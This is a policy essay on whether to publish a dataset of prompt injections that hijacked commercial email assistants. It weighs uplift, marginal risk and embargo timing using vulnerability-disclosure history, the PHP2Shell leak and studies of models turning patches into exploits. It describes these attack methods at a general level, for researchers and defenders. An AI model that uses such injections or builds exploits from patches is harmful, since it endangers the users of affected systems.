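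The main problem with this position is that no team decides for the whole field. If the other nine groups will publish regardless, a team that withholds its dataset barely delays attackers and deprives defenders of the data. For example, while OpenAI was still withholding the full GPT-2 model, two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version, partly to show that holding the original back was futile.

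A team estimating the harm from publishing a dataset should consider how likely others are to publish similar material, and how soon. Suppose the Larkfield team thinks there is an 80% chance that someone else will publish comparable injections in six months, and a 20% chance that nobody will for at least two years. Withholding the dataset would then keep the material from attackers for an average of 9.6 of the next 24 months (80% of 6 plus 20% of 24), or 40% of the time. The team should therefore count about 40% of the two-year harm against publication. It would count all of that harm under Shevlane and Dafoe's rule, and none of it if it reasoned that "someone else will publish it anyway".

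The team should also consider whether its choice would change the 80%. If three groups that know one another work on a kind of attack, one group's decision not to publish may persuade the others to hold back too, so Shevlane and Dafoe's question is a good guide. It's a poor guide for ordinary jailbreaks, because far too many people publish them for any agreement to hold.

Shevlane and Dafoe would also exclude the argument that a publication adds little to existing literature. This exclusion is harder to defend, because no decision by today's researchers can withdraw JailbreakDB and its copies. But a long series of papers can do a lot of harm even if each adds only a little to the one before, so Shevlane and Dafoe recommend assessing a whole strand of research. Some people dismissed the danger of GPT-2 because its text was hard to steer, and later models soon began to remove that limitation.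 A team can take the existing literature as its starting point and still ask what would happen if everyone kept publishing similar work.

### Marginal risk

The existing literature has a central place in the approach of Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They studied the release of open models, whose weights anyone can download, and asked about marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds to what society already faces. Their framework has six steps:

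1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
4. Give evidence of the marginal risk.
5. Assess how easily new or improved defences could deal with it.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied this to seven studies of different kinds of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. Some studies, for instance, showed that a language model could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but not that it gave more than a web search would. Kapoor and colleagues themselves judged the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open models had made these much easier to create without special skills, victims had already suffered, and good defences seemed unlikely. They judged the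 risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because older tools already existed and defenders could use the models too.

Marginal risk and uplift are closely related frameworks with different strengths. Shevlane and Dafoe's is better at identifying who would gain from which part of a release. Kapoor and colleagues' is stricter about evidence and requires an explicit baseline. The Larkfield team could compare full publication with publishing nothing, with a paper that describes the attacks but omits the files, or with gated access. If it has already decided to publish the paper, it should count only what the files would add, because comparing full publication with publishing nothing would attribute to the dataset harm that the paper would cause anyway.

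Strict standards of evidence have a drawback when a release can't be undone, because a team in a hurry could easily mistake a lack of evidence of risk for evidence that the risk is low. Kapoor and colleagues say that the incomplete studies are not enough to show an increased risk, though they aren't necessarily flawed. They also say that their framework can't weigh risks against benefits or cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

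Estimates of marginal risk also become outdated quickly. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders, and they knew of no criminals who had used open models to automate the search for flaws. *SoK: Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) reports that open models can now find and confirm flaws in real software without human help. That doesn't prove the balance has changed, but the 2024 evidence is no longer enough to call the risk low.

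### Rebuilding attacks from hints

The best evidence on whether attackers can recreate material that researchers withhold comes from software security. When developers fix a flaw, they often publish the corrected code, called a patch, and the change can show an attacker where the flaw was. Finding and exploiting the flaw used to take an expert days or weeks.

Madhavapeddy (2026), in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, describes fixing a flaw in cohttp, a web library for the programming language OCaml. Before posting the fix, he asked the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro to look for problems of the same general type. It found several, and his agent wrote a working exploit in under a minute. Within about ten minutes of posting the proposed fix publicly, he saw probes for that kind of flaw in his own website's logs. He concluded that automated systems were watching public code.

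The case is less conclusive than it sounds because it involves only one website, and scanners try common attacks on websites all the time, so some of the probes might have arrived anyway. He also pointed his agent at the affected code, which gave it more information than a rumour would. An older experiment that Madhavapeddy cites measures more cleanly how much a hint helps. Fang and colleagues tested an agent built on GPT-4 on 15 known flaws. It exploited 87% of them when given the public description and 7% without it.

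In *“No Public PoC” Is Dead* (2026), Anyday Security gave the open model GLM 5.3 the public advisories and patches for hundreds of flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Windows and Linux. (A PoC, or proof of concept, demonstrates that a flaw is real.) The model reproduced more than 200 of the flaws, at a median cost of $25.42. For 80% of the flaws where the model built a working exploit, the company found no public exploit it could have copied.

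Anyday Security, which sells access to a service based on this work, doesn't give the exact number of flaws attempted, so nobody can calculate a success rate. Its count of 200 includes any flaw the model could use to crash the software, and the company doesn't report how many became working exploits. A crash confirms that the model found the flaw, but most attackers want to steal data or take control of a computer.

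Independent tests support the general claim, though at higher prices. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave GLM 5.3 only what was public when each of six Firefox versions came out. This included fixes that Mozilla had published in its code but not yet delivered to users. Mozilla had described these fixes as ordinary improvements, but the model still picked out the ones that mattered, according to *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (KIberblick, 2026). The model built a web page that could steal a file from any visitor using the current version, and the attack worked against all six versions. No provider's safeguards stopped it. Similar attempts on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing.

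The AI company Anthropic tested its own models in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026). Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model, was given 18 Firefox patches and 21 Windows patches, and built eight working exploits from each set. Anthropic has a commercial interest in impressive models, but a separate program checked each exploit. It ran the Firefox exploits against both the unpatched and the patched software, and the Windows exploits on a fresh machine. The Firefox test used only the part of the browser that runs code from web pages, so those exploits would not by themselves take over a full browser.

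| Test | Model | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyday Security, browsers and operating systems | GLM 5.3 (open) | At least a crash for more than 200 flaws, out of hundreds | Median $25.42 |
| Ament and colleagues, Firefox | GLM 5.3 (open) | Working attacks on 6 of 6 versions | About $1,000 per version |
| Xiao and colleagues, Windows | Claude Mythos Preview (restricted) | Crashes for 18 of 21 flaws | About $2,200 in total |
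| Xiao and colleagues, Windows | Claude Mythos Preview (restricted) | Working exploits for 8 of 21 flaws | About $15,700 in total |

In the Windows test, a crash cost about $120 and a working exploit about $2,000, so an attacker should not expect to pay $25 for a reliable attack on a modern browser, although Anyday Security describes one Linux exploit that cost $48.65. Exploits for easier targets can cost even less. *A Multi-Agent Framework for Automated Exploit Generation with Constraint-Guided Comprehension and Reflection* (2026) reports an average of $0.97 and eight minutes per flaw for a system that writes exploits for Java and JavaScript code. A small criminal group could afford any of these prices, which matters more than the differences between them.

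Records of real attacks don't yet show the change we would expect from these tests. Lbath and colleagues measured the delay between the publication of a flaw and its appearance in the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers have used. Among flaws that reached the catalogue within 90 days, the median delay was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. In 2026, public exploit code has appeared a median of five days after a flaw's publication, compared with one or two days from 2020 to 2025. Madhavapeddy cites figures from the security company Mandiant, in which the average time from patch to first attack fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to minus seven in 2025, meaning that attacks typically came before the patch. But Lbath and colleagues point out that this average had already fallen to five days by 2023, before language models were finding flaws in real software.

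Attackers may be slow to adopt the new methods, or the catalogue may miss what they do with them. The catalogue data also stop in mid-July 2026, before GLM 5.3 was released in August. The experiments are good evidence of what attackers can do, and the catalogue is some evidence that few were doing it by the summer.

### What cheap rebuilding changes

Withholding material delays attackers less if they can rebuild it from a hint. Suppose the Larkfield team publishes a paper that explains which kind of injection defeats which assistant, but keeps the 20,000 examples private. A few years ago, a reader might have needed weeks of trial and error to recreate the successful ones. An attacker with a model might now do it in a day, because they can test each attempt by emailing their own account. The paper could then need an embargo as much as the data does.

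Publication also adds less to what attackers can do. If a model can produce equally good injections for $1,000, the files save a determined attacker at most about $1,000 and a few days. This saving matters because some people who would copy a free file would never spend $1,000 or learn how to direct a model, but it is far less than the full value of the attacks.

Defenders also gain less from a published dataset, because they can run the same models. For a familiar kind of attack, the choice between publishing and withholding may therefore matter less than either side of the debate assumes. It matters more where models can't easily test their own output. A model can test within minutes whether an exploit crashes a browser, but testing whether a redesigned toxin is still poisonous requires laboratory work.

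How long withholding a dataset protects users may depend on how far open models lag behind closed ones. Companies can block requests to their own models, as happened when Madhavapeddy tried Claude Fable, his first choice. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts open models six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute estimates four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Withholding an attack dataset might therefore protect users for about half a year if only the best closed models can rebuild it today, but perhaps only for days if an open model already can.

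This assumes that prompt injections and jailbreaks behave like software flaws. They probably do, since language models already write good variants of known attacks. But there seems to be no published test of how well a model can rebuild an attack dataset from the paper that describes it. The Larkfield team could run one for a few hundred dollars by giving an open model its draft paper and counting the working injections the model produces.

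### Whether attackers use what researchers publish

The closest precedent is the long argument over open-source offensive security tools. Security professionals write these to test their clients' defences, and many put them online for anyone to use. When Litvak began studying the subject for *Advanced Pasta Threat* (2020), he found very little evidence for either side. He compiled dozens of published code libraries, searched a large malware database for matching code, and collected reports of attackers using such tools.

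The project covered 129 tools, whose users ranged from low-level malware gangs to state-sponsored groups, according to Information Security Buzz (2020). PortSwigger's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* ranks tools for controlling a victim's computer remotely and libraries for hiding code in a running program's memory as the most popular. TechRadar's *Cybercriminals are turning security tools into a means of attack* describes another count, which found two well-known testing tools on 25% of the servers that attackers were using to control infected machines. One of the two, Cobalt Strike, is a commercial product, so attackers also obtain tools that aren't free. The researchers attributed the tools' popularity partly to thorough documentation and graphical interfaces. That fits Shevlane and Dafoe's emphasis on the capacity to apply material, and suggests that a well-organised dataset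 with clear instructions would help attackers more than a messy one.

These studies show that attackers used published tools, but not how much the tools added to their abilities. State-sponsored groups could have written their own, and publication may only have saved them money. Trend Micro's *From Defense to Offense* reports that some criminals take complete projects from GitHub without changing them, but that security products often detect the well-known ones. Litvak also used the shared code to write rules for detecting malware. Publication may therefore have helped attackers to start and defenders to catch them, and none of these counts shows which effect was larger.

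Attackers have their own ways of sharing jailbreaks. *Do Anything Now* (2023) traced jailbreak prompts across the internet and found that they usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached dedicated websites an average of 23 days later. Prompts that began on Discord took longer to spread, and some people there asked others to keep them off public platforms to avoid detection. They evidently believed that publicity would make their jailbreaks less useful. If they were right, publishing a jailbreak that is already circulating privately could hurt attackers more than it helps them.

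Some attackers may not need a collection of jailbreaks. A security consultant told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2, an open model, to help with hacking (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). A dataset of jailbreaks for closed models would mainly help people who want those models in particular, perhaps because they are more capable.

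Reports from AI companies describe actual misuse in more detail. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from fraud to espionage. One was an exploit-writing operation run by Chinese undergraduates. According to CyberScoop's summary, the report shows that AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers had over lone criminals. An Anthropic report from August 2025 describes an extortion campaign in which the attacker used public information-gathering tools to find targets and Claude to help break in. These cases make it more plausible that modestly skilled attackers could make use of a technical dataset.

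The reports can't show how much attackers rely on researchers' publications. Anthropic scores misuse by the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the possible or actual damage. These scores don't distinguish between what attackers took from published research and what they worked out themselves. The company also sees only the use of its own models, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya notes in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, and the most careful attackers may avoid those models.

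No one appears to have measured how often attackers use academic attack datasets, or how many attacks would not have happened without them. Researchers have had to guess at much simpler facts, such as which jailbreaks people choose. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) simulated the choices of users on a public jailbreak site to model how jailbreaks rise and fall in popularity. It assumed that novices would favour prompts with more votes and that experienced users would follow the latest ones. Those assumptions are reasonable for testing a detector, but they provide no evidence about what real users chose.

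### Running an uplift trial

The Larkfield team could measure uplift for its own dataset without outside data. It might recruit 90 people with modest technical skills and give each the same AI model, a test account with one of the assistants and eight hours to find a working injection. A third would get nothing else, a third would also get the draft paper, and a third would get both the paper and the full dataset. If 50% of the first group succeeded, 75% of the second and 80% of the third, the paper would account for about 25 percentage points of uplift and the dataset for about five more.

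With 30 people in each group, a five-point difference could easily be chance, and the true effect of the dataset could be much larger. Recording how long each person took would give the team more information from the same number of people. The team could also replace the volunteers with AI agents and repeat the trial hundreds of times, although an agent may fail where a person would succeed, or the reverse. Results from volunteers may not apply to criminals either, because a criminal with a month might gain less from the dataset than a volunteer with eight hours.

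The files would probably look most dangerous in a trial run now, while 3,000 of the injections still work. Attackers would see the files only after publication, and by then the four companies might have blocked many of the injections. The team should therefore repeat the trial once the companies have had a chance to respond, and base its decision on the second result.

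## What the disclosure of software flaws shows about timing

Security researchers have argued for decades about how long to keep a newly found software flaw secret, and their experience is the best available guide to how long a team should hold back an attack dataset. Most now practise coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the vendor (the company or project responsible for the software) before the public. They settled on this after indefinite secrecy and immediate publication both left users exposed.

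### From silence to deadlines

In the 1980s, people who found a flaw usually reported it privately to the vendor. From 1988 they could also report it to CERT, a clearing house at Carnegie Mellon University that the US government funded after a worm disrupted much of the early internet. CERT generally published nothing until the vendor had a fix, and at first it gave vendors no deadline. Some vendors took years or ignored the reports. Attackers sometimes knew about these flaws, but users who had never heard of them couldn't protect themselves.

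Frustrated researchers began to publish the full details of flaws immediately, an approach known as full disclosure. Their main outlet was Bugtraq, a mailing list founded in 1993. Many posts included a working exploit so that no vendor could dismiss the flaw as theoretical. But attackers got the exploit on the same day as everyone else, often before there was a patch. In 2001, after several destructive worms, Scott Culp of Microsoft called the practice "information anarchy" and argued that researchers could warn people about a flaw without publishing instructions for exploiting it.

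The compromise was to give vendors a deadline. In 2000 CERT announced that it would publish flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor had a patch. Project Zero, a team that Google set up in 2014 to find serious flaws in widely used software, chose 90 days. Many other research teams modelled their policies on Project Zero's, according to ITPro's *Google's Project Zero trials 120 day disclosure window for new software flaws*.

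A deadline is useful because the vendor has a reason to delay. The vendor pays for the patch, while its customers suffer most of the harm from attacks. A deadline gives the vendor time to write and test a patch, and the vendor knows when the flaw will become public. The researcher doesn't have to negotiate over publication. Users spend less time exposed to a flaw that someone else may find. If the vendor meets the deadline, publication helps attackers only against people who haven't installed the patch.

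In February 2015, Google (2015) reported that vendors had fixed 85% of 154 Project Zero flaws within 90 days, and 95% of the 73 reported and fixed since October 1, 2014. Both figures overstate how often vendors met the deadline, because they leave out flaws that vendors hadn't yet fixed. This inflates the second figure more, because any flaw reported after mid-November and included in the count had to have been fixed in under 90 days.

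### Swire's account of when disclosure helps

The law professor Peter Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, tried to explain why experts disagreed about secrecy. Cryptographers say there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers say that loose lips sink ships. Swire argued that each is right in its own setting, because disclosure improves security when it helps defenders more than it helps attackers. Publishing the code of an open-source program lets many people repair it and tells attackers little they couldn't learn anyway, whereas publishing the position of a minefield helps attackers more than it helps defenders.

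Secrecy protects less when attackers can try many times, learn from each attempt and share what they learn. A pit covered with leaves will catch the first intruder, but survivors will remember where it is and tell others. Swire thought that secrecy did little for mass-market software, because anyone can buy a copy of a popular program and attack it thousands of times at home. Secrecy protects more when the defence works well the first time and defenders can change it before the next attack.

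By this reasoning, keeping the Larkfield team's prompt injections secret would not protect email assistants for long either, because attackers can test as many injections as they like. But the companies that run the assistants can change their defences daily, which favours secrecy.

The balance also changes once a patch is released. Before then, most users can do little with the details of a flaw except switch the software off. Afterwards, the details help them judge how urgent the patch is and check whether anyone has already attacked them.

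### Evidence on patches and attacks

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) combined records from CERT and SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq, to test whether publishing a flaw speeds up its patch. They estimated that a vendor's chance of releasing a patch at any given moment rose nearly two and a half times once the flaw was public. For example, a vendor with a 1% chance of releasing a patch each day would take 100 days on average, and one with a 2.5% chance would take 40. Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws, and open-source vendors were faster than others.

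The published flaws were not chosen at random, so part of the effect may come from differences between the flaws. But the researchers found consistent results in a second dataset, and the effect is in the direction we would expect from the vendors' incentives.

Faster patches may not help much if publication leads to many more attacks in the meantime. *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2011) compared attacks on flaws that researchers had published immediately with attacks on other flaws, using security alerts from 960 clients of a US network-monitoring company. Immediate publication made attacks start sooner and slightly increased the share of systems that attackers targeted, but slightly reduced the total volume of attacks. Defenders also hear about a published flaw sooner, which might explain the fall in volume. However, the alerts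 don't show how many attempted attacks succeeded, and clients who pay for monitoring are probably better defended than most.

An earlier study, *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006), found that patched flaws attracted more attacks on average than secret flaws or published flaws without a patch. When a vendor patched a flaw the public hadn't known about, attacks spiked and then declined, probably because the patch revealed the flaw.

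All this evidence predates models that can turn a patch or a description into an exploit with little effort. The finding about vendors probably still holds, because publication still embarrasses them. The finding that immediate publication has little effect on the volume of attacks is now much riskier to rely on.

### Publishing a warning and publishing an exploit

A researcher can publish the existence of a flaw, its technical details and a working exploit at different times. In July 2025, Project Zero began publishing warnings before the technical details. Willis (2025) explained that, within about a week of reporting a flaw, it would name the vendor and product and give the date of the report and the disclosure deadline. One aim was to alert companies that build products on another vendor's software, since users are safe only after those companies have passed on the patch and users have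 installed it. Project Zero withheld technical details and exploit code until the deadline, and Willis said the warnings would not help attackers, according to iTnews' *Google's Project Zero to make faster vulnerability announcements*.

Technical details carry more risk. ITPro describes attackers scanning for vulnerable F5 Networks systems shortly after details of several critical flaws in them became public. With a working exploit, attackers don't even need to interpret the details.

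In June 2026, a pseudonymous researcher called bikini put about 15 exploits for open-source software on GitHub without telling the projects' maintainers, and soon added more, bringing the total to over 30. The researcher had used OpenAI's models to automate the search for flaws. In *Researcher Explains Release of Undisclosed Zero-Day Exploits* (Poireault, 2026), bikini justified the release by saying that people learn more from exploits that work on current software, and that having to install outdated programs puts beginners off. This argument would also support publishing attack datasets while the attacks still work, but in both cases some of the beginners who benefit are criminals.

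A security analyst, Ethan Andrews, told Poireault that attackers were already using the most severe of these flaws, which was in a widely used networking library. The library's maintainers had written a fix but hadn't yet put it in a formal release. It is hard to say how much bikini was to blame, because another researcher had reported the same flaw and a security company had published it through formal channels. Defenders used the exploits as well. Andrews wrote 44 detection rules in response and put them online, but anyone without such rules had no protection until the patches came.

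### Project Zero's shorter deadlines

Under Project Zero's 2021 "90 + 30" policy, a vendor had 90 days to release a patch. If it met that deadline, Project Zero published the details 30 days after the patch, to give users time to install it. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) ended this arrangement on November 13, 2026. Project Zero now publishes the details 90 days after reporting a flaw to the vendor, regardless of when the patch comes out. This period will fall to 60 days on February 2, 2027, and to 30 days on January 3, 2028.

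The table shows the effect on two example flaws from Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, one patched 47 days after the report and the other after 83.

| Policy | Details of the flaw patched on day 47 | Details of the flaw patched on day 83 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 + 30 | Day 77, 30 days after the patch | Day 113, 30 days after the patch |
| Flat 90 | Day 90, 43 days after the patch | Day 90, 7 days after the patch |
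| Flat 60 | Day 60, 13 days after the patch | Day 60, 23 days before the patch |
| Flat 30 | Day 30, 17 days before the patch | Day 30, 53 days before the patch |

The flat 90-day period keeps a flaw secret for longer if the vendor patches it before day 60, unless the vendor asks for earlier publication. The pressure on vendors will come from the later cuts.

Silvanovich's main reason is that language models have made it more likely that an attacker will find the same flaw during the embargo. They have also made the 30-day wait after a patch almost pointless, since attackers can work out the flaw from the patch, and she thinks it reasonable to assume that they do so at once. This exaggerates their speed only slightly. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) reports that one attacker built a working exploit within nine hours of disclosure. Project Zero also finds several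 flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and can no longer negotiate with vendors over each one. It will still track whether vendors have fixed their flaws, but this won't affect when it discloses them.

Vendors objected that cutting the deadline immediately would give attackers details of unfixed flaws while vendors were still improving their methods. They also feared that a very short deadline would push Project Zero's reports ahead of more serious flaws from other sources, and that some vendors would decide they couldn't meet it and give up. In response, Silvanovich introduced the cuts gradually. This deals reasonably well with the first and last objections, but a vendor with 30 days to fix one flaw will still be tempted to put off a worse one that has no deadline.

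The policy has a few exceptions. Project Zero follows separate Google rules for flaws that attackers are already exploiting. It may publish details early if someone else has made them public, and it will still occasionally allow extra time for problems such as flaws in computer chips.

### The PHP leak

In October 2026, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, patched two critical flaws known together as PHP2Shell. A developer had noticed signs of one of them in 2024, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). Nobody had found a way to exploit it, and every proposed fix had drawbacks, such as breaking other software. The security team decided by consensus and couldn't agree, so work stalled and restarted for months.

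On August 11, 2026, the security firm Calif reported an attack that used the same problem to let an outsider run code on a server. OpenAI independently reported the root cause that day. Fixing it became the top priority, and the patch came out 71 days later. The problem had been a theoretical concern for two years, but it was fixed only after a private demonstration. This supports the old argument of Bugtraq's users that vendors respond to working exploits. It doesn't support their habit of publishing exploits, because this demonstration was private.

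Close to 100 vendors were preparing for a joint release on October 22, but news of the PHP flaws leaked two days early. Daubois (2026) recounts in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* that a post appeared on Hacker News, screenshots spread on social media, and the security company watchTowr then publicly confirmed the flaws. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that a forum user who broke the embargo hadn't known about it. PHP brought the release forward by a day.

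Chainguard, a company that supplies secure versions of open-source software, published the fix about six hours before even the new release time. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that other security vendors had confirmed exploits in use. Nils Adermann, a PHP Foundation board member, replied that they had seen only people probing and trying to exploit the flaws. In *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, Barnes (2026) sided with Adermann and pointed out that no embargo would last if probing were enough to end it. That seems right. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon had recorded an attempt as early as October 17, but an attempt doesn't show that anyone had a working exploit.

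Lorenc's account gives a stronger argument for short embargoes. On October 16, one of the original researchers told Chainguard that something was coming in PHP. That night Chainguard found the flaw using its own tools and a frontier AI model with a basic prompt. Lorenc had a reason to make the discovery sound easy, because that helped justify his decision. But if he is right, a warning that names only the product can now be enough for a skilled team to find the flaw, and Project Zero's 2025 assurance about bare warnings looks doubtful.

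Mass attacks began shortly after the patches were released, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026). Nine days after the release, Whittaker (2026) judged in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* that a wave of mass hacking had largely been averted. The embargo deserves some of the credit because it held for ten weeks, long enough to produce a patch. But companies and governments also took hundreds of websites offline as a precaution (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*), so we can't tell from the outcome how much the embargo achieved.

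Project Zero's future deadlines would have been too short for this repair. A 60-day deadline, counted from Calif's report, would have expired on October 10, eight days before the maintainers finished the code, which changed 390 files. A 30-day deadline would have expired on September 10, before they had submitted the fix for review.

### OpenAI's five-stage plan

On the day of the PHP release, OpenAI proposed a process for critical flaws that affect many products at once. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes five stages:

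1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw and build a fix, then use frontier models to look for ways around it.
2. Organisations that need time to protect others get a head start. A distributor might adapt the fix for older versions, for example, and a security company might write filters that block attacks.
3. Responders bring in governments.
4. Once the fix and the plans for disclosure are settled, maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
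5. After the release, responders publish guidance and help operators to install the patch.

Maintainers decide who hears about a flaw first, based on an organisation's role in protecting others, how much time it needs and whether it can keep the flaw secret. Some participants get only the signs of an attack to look for in their logs, while others get a working exploit. The group reconsiders the disclosure date if the flaw leaks, if attackers start to use it, if a public patch reveals it or if slow repairs increase the risk to users.

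OpenAI has asked for advice on how long embargoes should last and how to weigh wide early notice against the risk of leaks. If 100 organisations each have an independent 1% chance of leaking, the chance that at least one does is 63%. With four organisations, it is about 4%. The Larkfield team has only four companies to tell, so its secret would be much easier to keep than PHP's, although each company might have to share it with many employees.

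### How far the comparison holds for attack datasets

A patch can remove a software flaw completely, so the inputs that used to trigger it become harmless. Nobody can yet do this for prompt injection. A company could train a detector on the Larkfield team's 3,000 working injections and catch nearly all of them, but attackers would write others, and Nasr and colleagues found that most published defences fail against attackers who adapt. If the team waited for companies to fix prompt injection before publishing, it might never publish.

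Software patches are less reliable than this contrast implies. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, had AI agents attack and repair software in five environments, some with undisclosed flaws. They looked at 524 intervals in which the defender's software had stopped the original exploit and didn't change between tests. Another exploit still worked in 92 of them (18%). In a related experiment, an attacking agent responded to each of the defender's code changes and won 115 of 117 rounds.

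Neither figure is a failure rate for finished patches. Many intervals came from the same sessions, so they aren't independent, and in some the defender was still working on the software. The attacker also won a round if the repair broke the program, even if no exploit got through. AI agents wrote the repairs, and experienced maintainers might have done better. But maintainers miss things too. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, reports that a new set of PHP patches on November 19 addressed an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell. Patches and detectors therefore differ in degree. A good patch usually closes a particular flaw for good, while a good detector makes a whole class of attacks harder but doesn't stop it entirely.

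Patches don't always reach users automatically. Browsers usually update themselves, but a PHP fix takes longer to reach a server, as Volker Dusch of the PHP Foundation explains in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026). InfoQ describes operators spending the day of the release working out whether they ran PHP and where to get the update. Commercial AI assistants are easier to protect than most software in this respect.

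| Target | Who can respond | How the response reaches users | What an embargo allows time for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in a browser | The browser's maker | Mostly automatic updates | A patch that may be complete |
| Flaw in PHP | PHP's maintainers, then distributors and server operators | Operators install it | A patch and preparations to distribute it |
| Commercial assistant open to prompt injection | The company that runs it | The company updates its own servers | Blocking known examples and improving a detector |
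| Downloaded model open to jailbreaks | The developer, in later versions only | Users replace their copies | Little for copies already in use |
| People who receive phishing emails | Email providers | Filters update, but people's habits barely change | Training filters on the new examples |

The evidence that publication speeds up patches applies best to the commercial assistant, because customers can blame a particular company for failing to respond. No single vendor is responsible for stopping phishing or fake news, so a deadline puts pressure on nobody in particular. In those cases, delaying publication helps only if the team uses the time to get examples to the people who run filters.

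Project Zero's flat deadline suits attack datasets better than the "90 + 30" policy it replaced. Under the old policy, the publication date depended on when the vendor released a patch, but prompt injection has no clear patch date. A flat deadline applies even if people disagree about whether the problem is fixed. Its length should depend on what companies can do in that time, such as retraining a detector, and on how soon someone else is likely to find the same attacks. Software flaws are only a rough guide to how soon that would happen, but Calif and OpenAI reported the same PHP problem on the same day, and Wiz, another security company, reported it within two weeks.

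If the Larkfield team told the four companies on January 26, 2027, the day its paper is due, the companies would have 197 days before the conference published the paper on August 11. A 60-day deadline would end on March 27 and a 90-day one on April 26. The conference timetable therefore gives the companies much longer than either deadline would, but it may also give attackers who find the injections independently too long to use them, and it leaves smaller developers without a warning for more than six months. The team could instead publish its findings and a few hundred test examples in late April, and decide later whether to release the other working injections.

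## Warning the developers of affected AI models before publication

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks that broke thirteen published defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. It is also an early example of AI researchers warning people before publishing an attack. Before submitting the paper, Tramèr and colleagues contacted the developers of every defence and offered code or examples so that they could check the results. The developers of twelve defences agreed that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth didn't reply. Tramèr and colleagues then put all their attack code online.

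Advance warning was fairly simple for the defences, because each had named authors and probably few users. The Larkfield team has attacks on commercial products, so it needs to protect those products' users as well as check its own results. It also has to work out whom to warn.

### Finding which products the attacks work on

The team knows that 3,000 of its prompt injections worked on at least one of four assistants. That isn't yet precise enough to report, because language models are partly random and an attack that works once may fail most of the time. An injection that succeeds 30% of the time has a 97% chance of working at least once in ten attempts. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public bug bounty for safety, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. It said it would accept prompt injections that hijack a user's AI agent only if they work at least half the time.

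Running all 3,000 injections ten times on four assistants would take 120,000 attempts. Sorting them into, say, 40 strategies and testing five examples of each would take only 8,000. The team should note the model, the version and how it reached the model, such as through a website or another company's app. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers say they need these details to fix a problem, but most reporting forms collect only the model's name.

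The team should also try the 200 selected injections on assistants it didn't study and on some open-weight models. Attacks on one model often work on others, and the team would also need to warn the company behind each product that fails the test.

### Why a dataset is harder to report than one flaw

A software flaw usually has one responsible vendor, but an attack dataset can affect a dozen companies. The company that runs an assistant may also have built it on another company's model. Either might be able to block the attacks, so both need to know. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms. A careful team can spare a day, but it would then have to keep in touch with every organisation and consider each one's opinion about when to publish.

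It is also hard to say when a company has fixed the weaknesses a dataset exposes, because some of the attacks may still work after it has blocked the rest. The team needs to decide in advance what response it will accept as sufficient, or the embargo could go on indefinitely.

A private warning does little for most users of open-weight models, because nobody can recall copies already downloaded. Businesses that run these models can add a detector, but the developer may not know who those businesses are. For these models, the team has to rely mainly on its estimate of uplift, and it could publish a detector before any attacks.

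### Where researchers can report attacks

*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes the reporting channels as they stood in August. Both authors have used them. Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks, which work for a wide range of harmful requests, in several companies' models. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers and governments.

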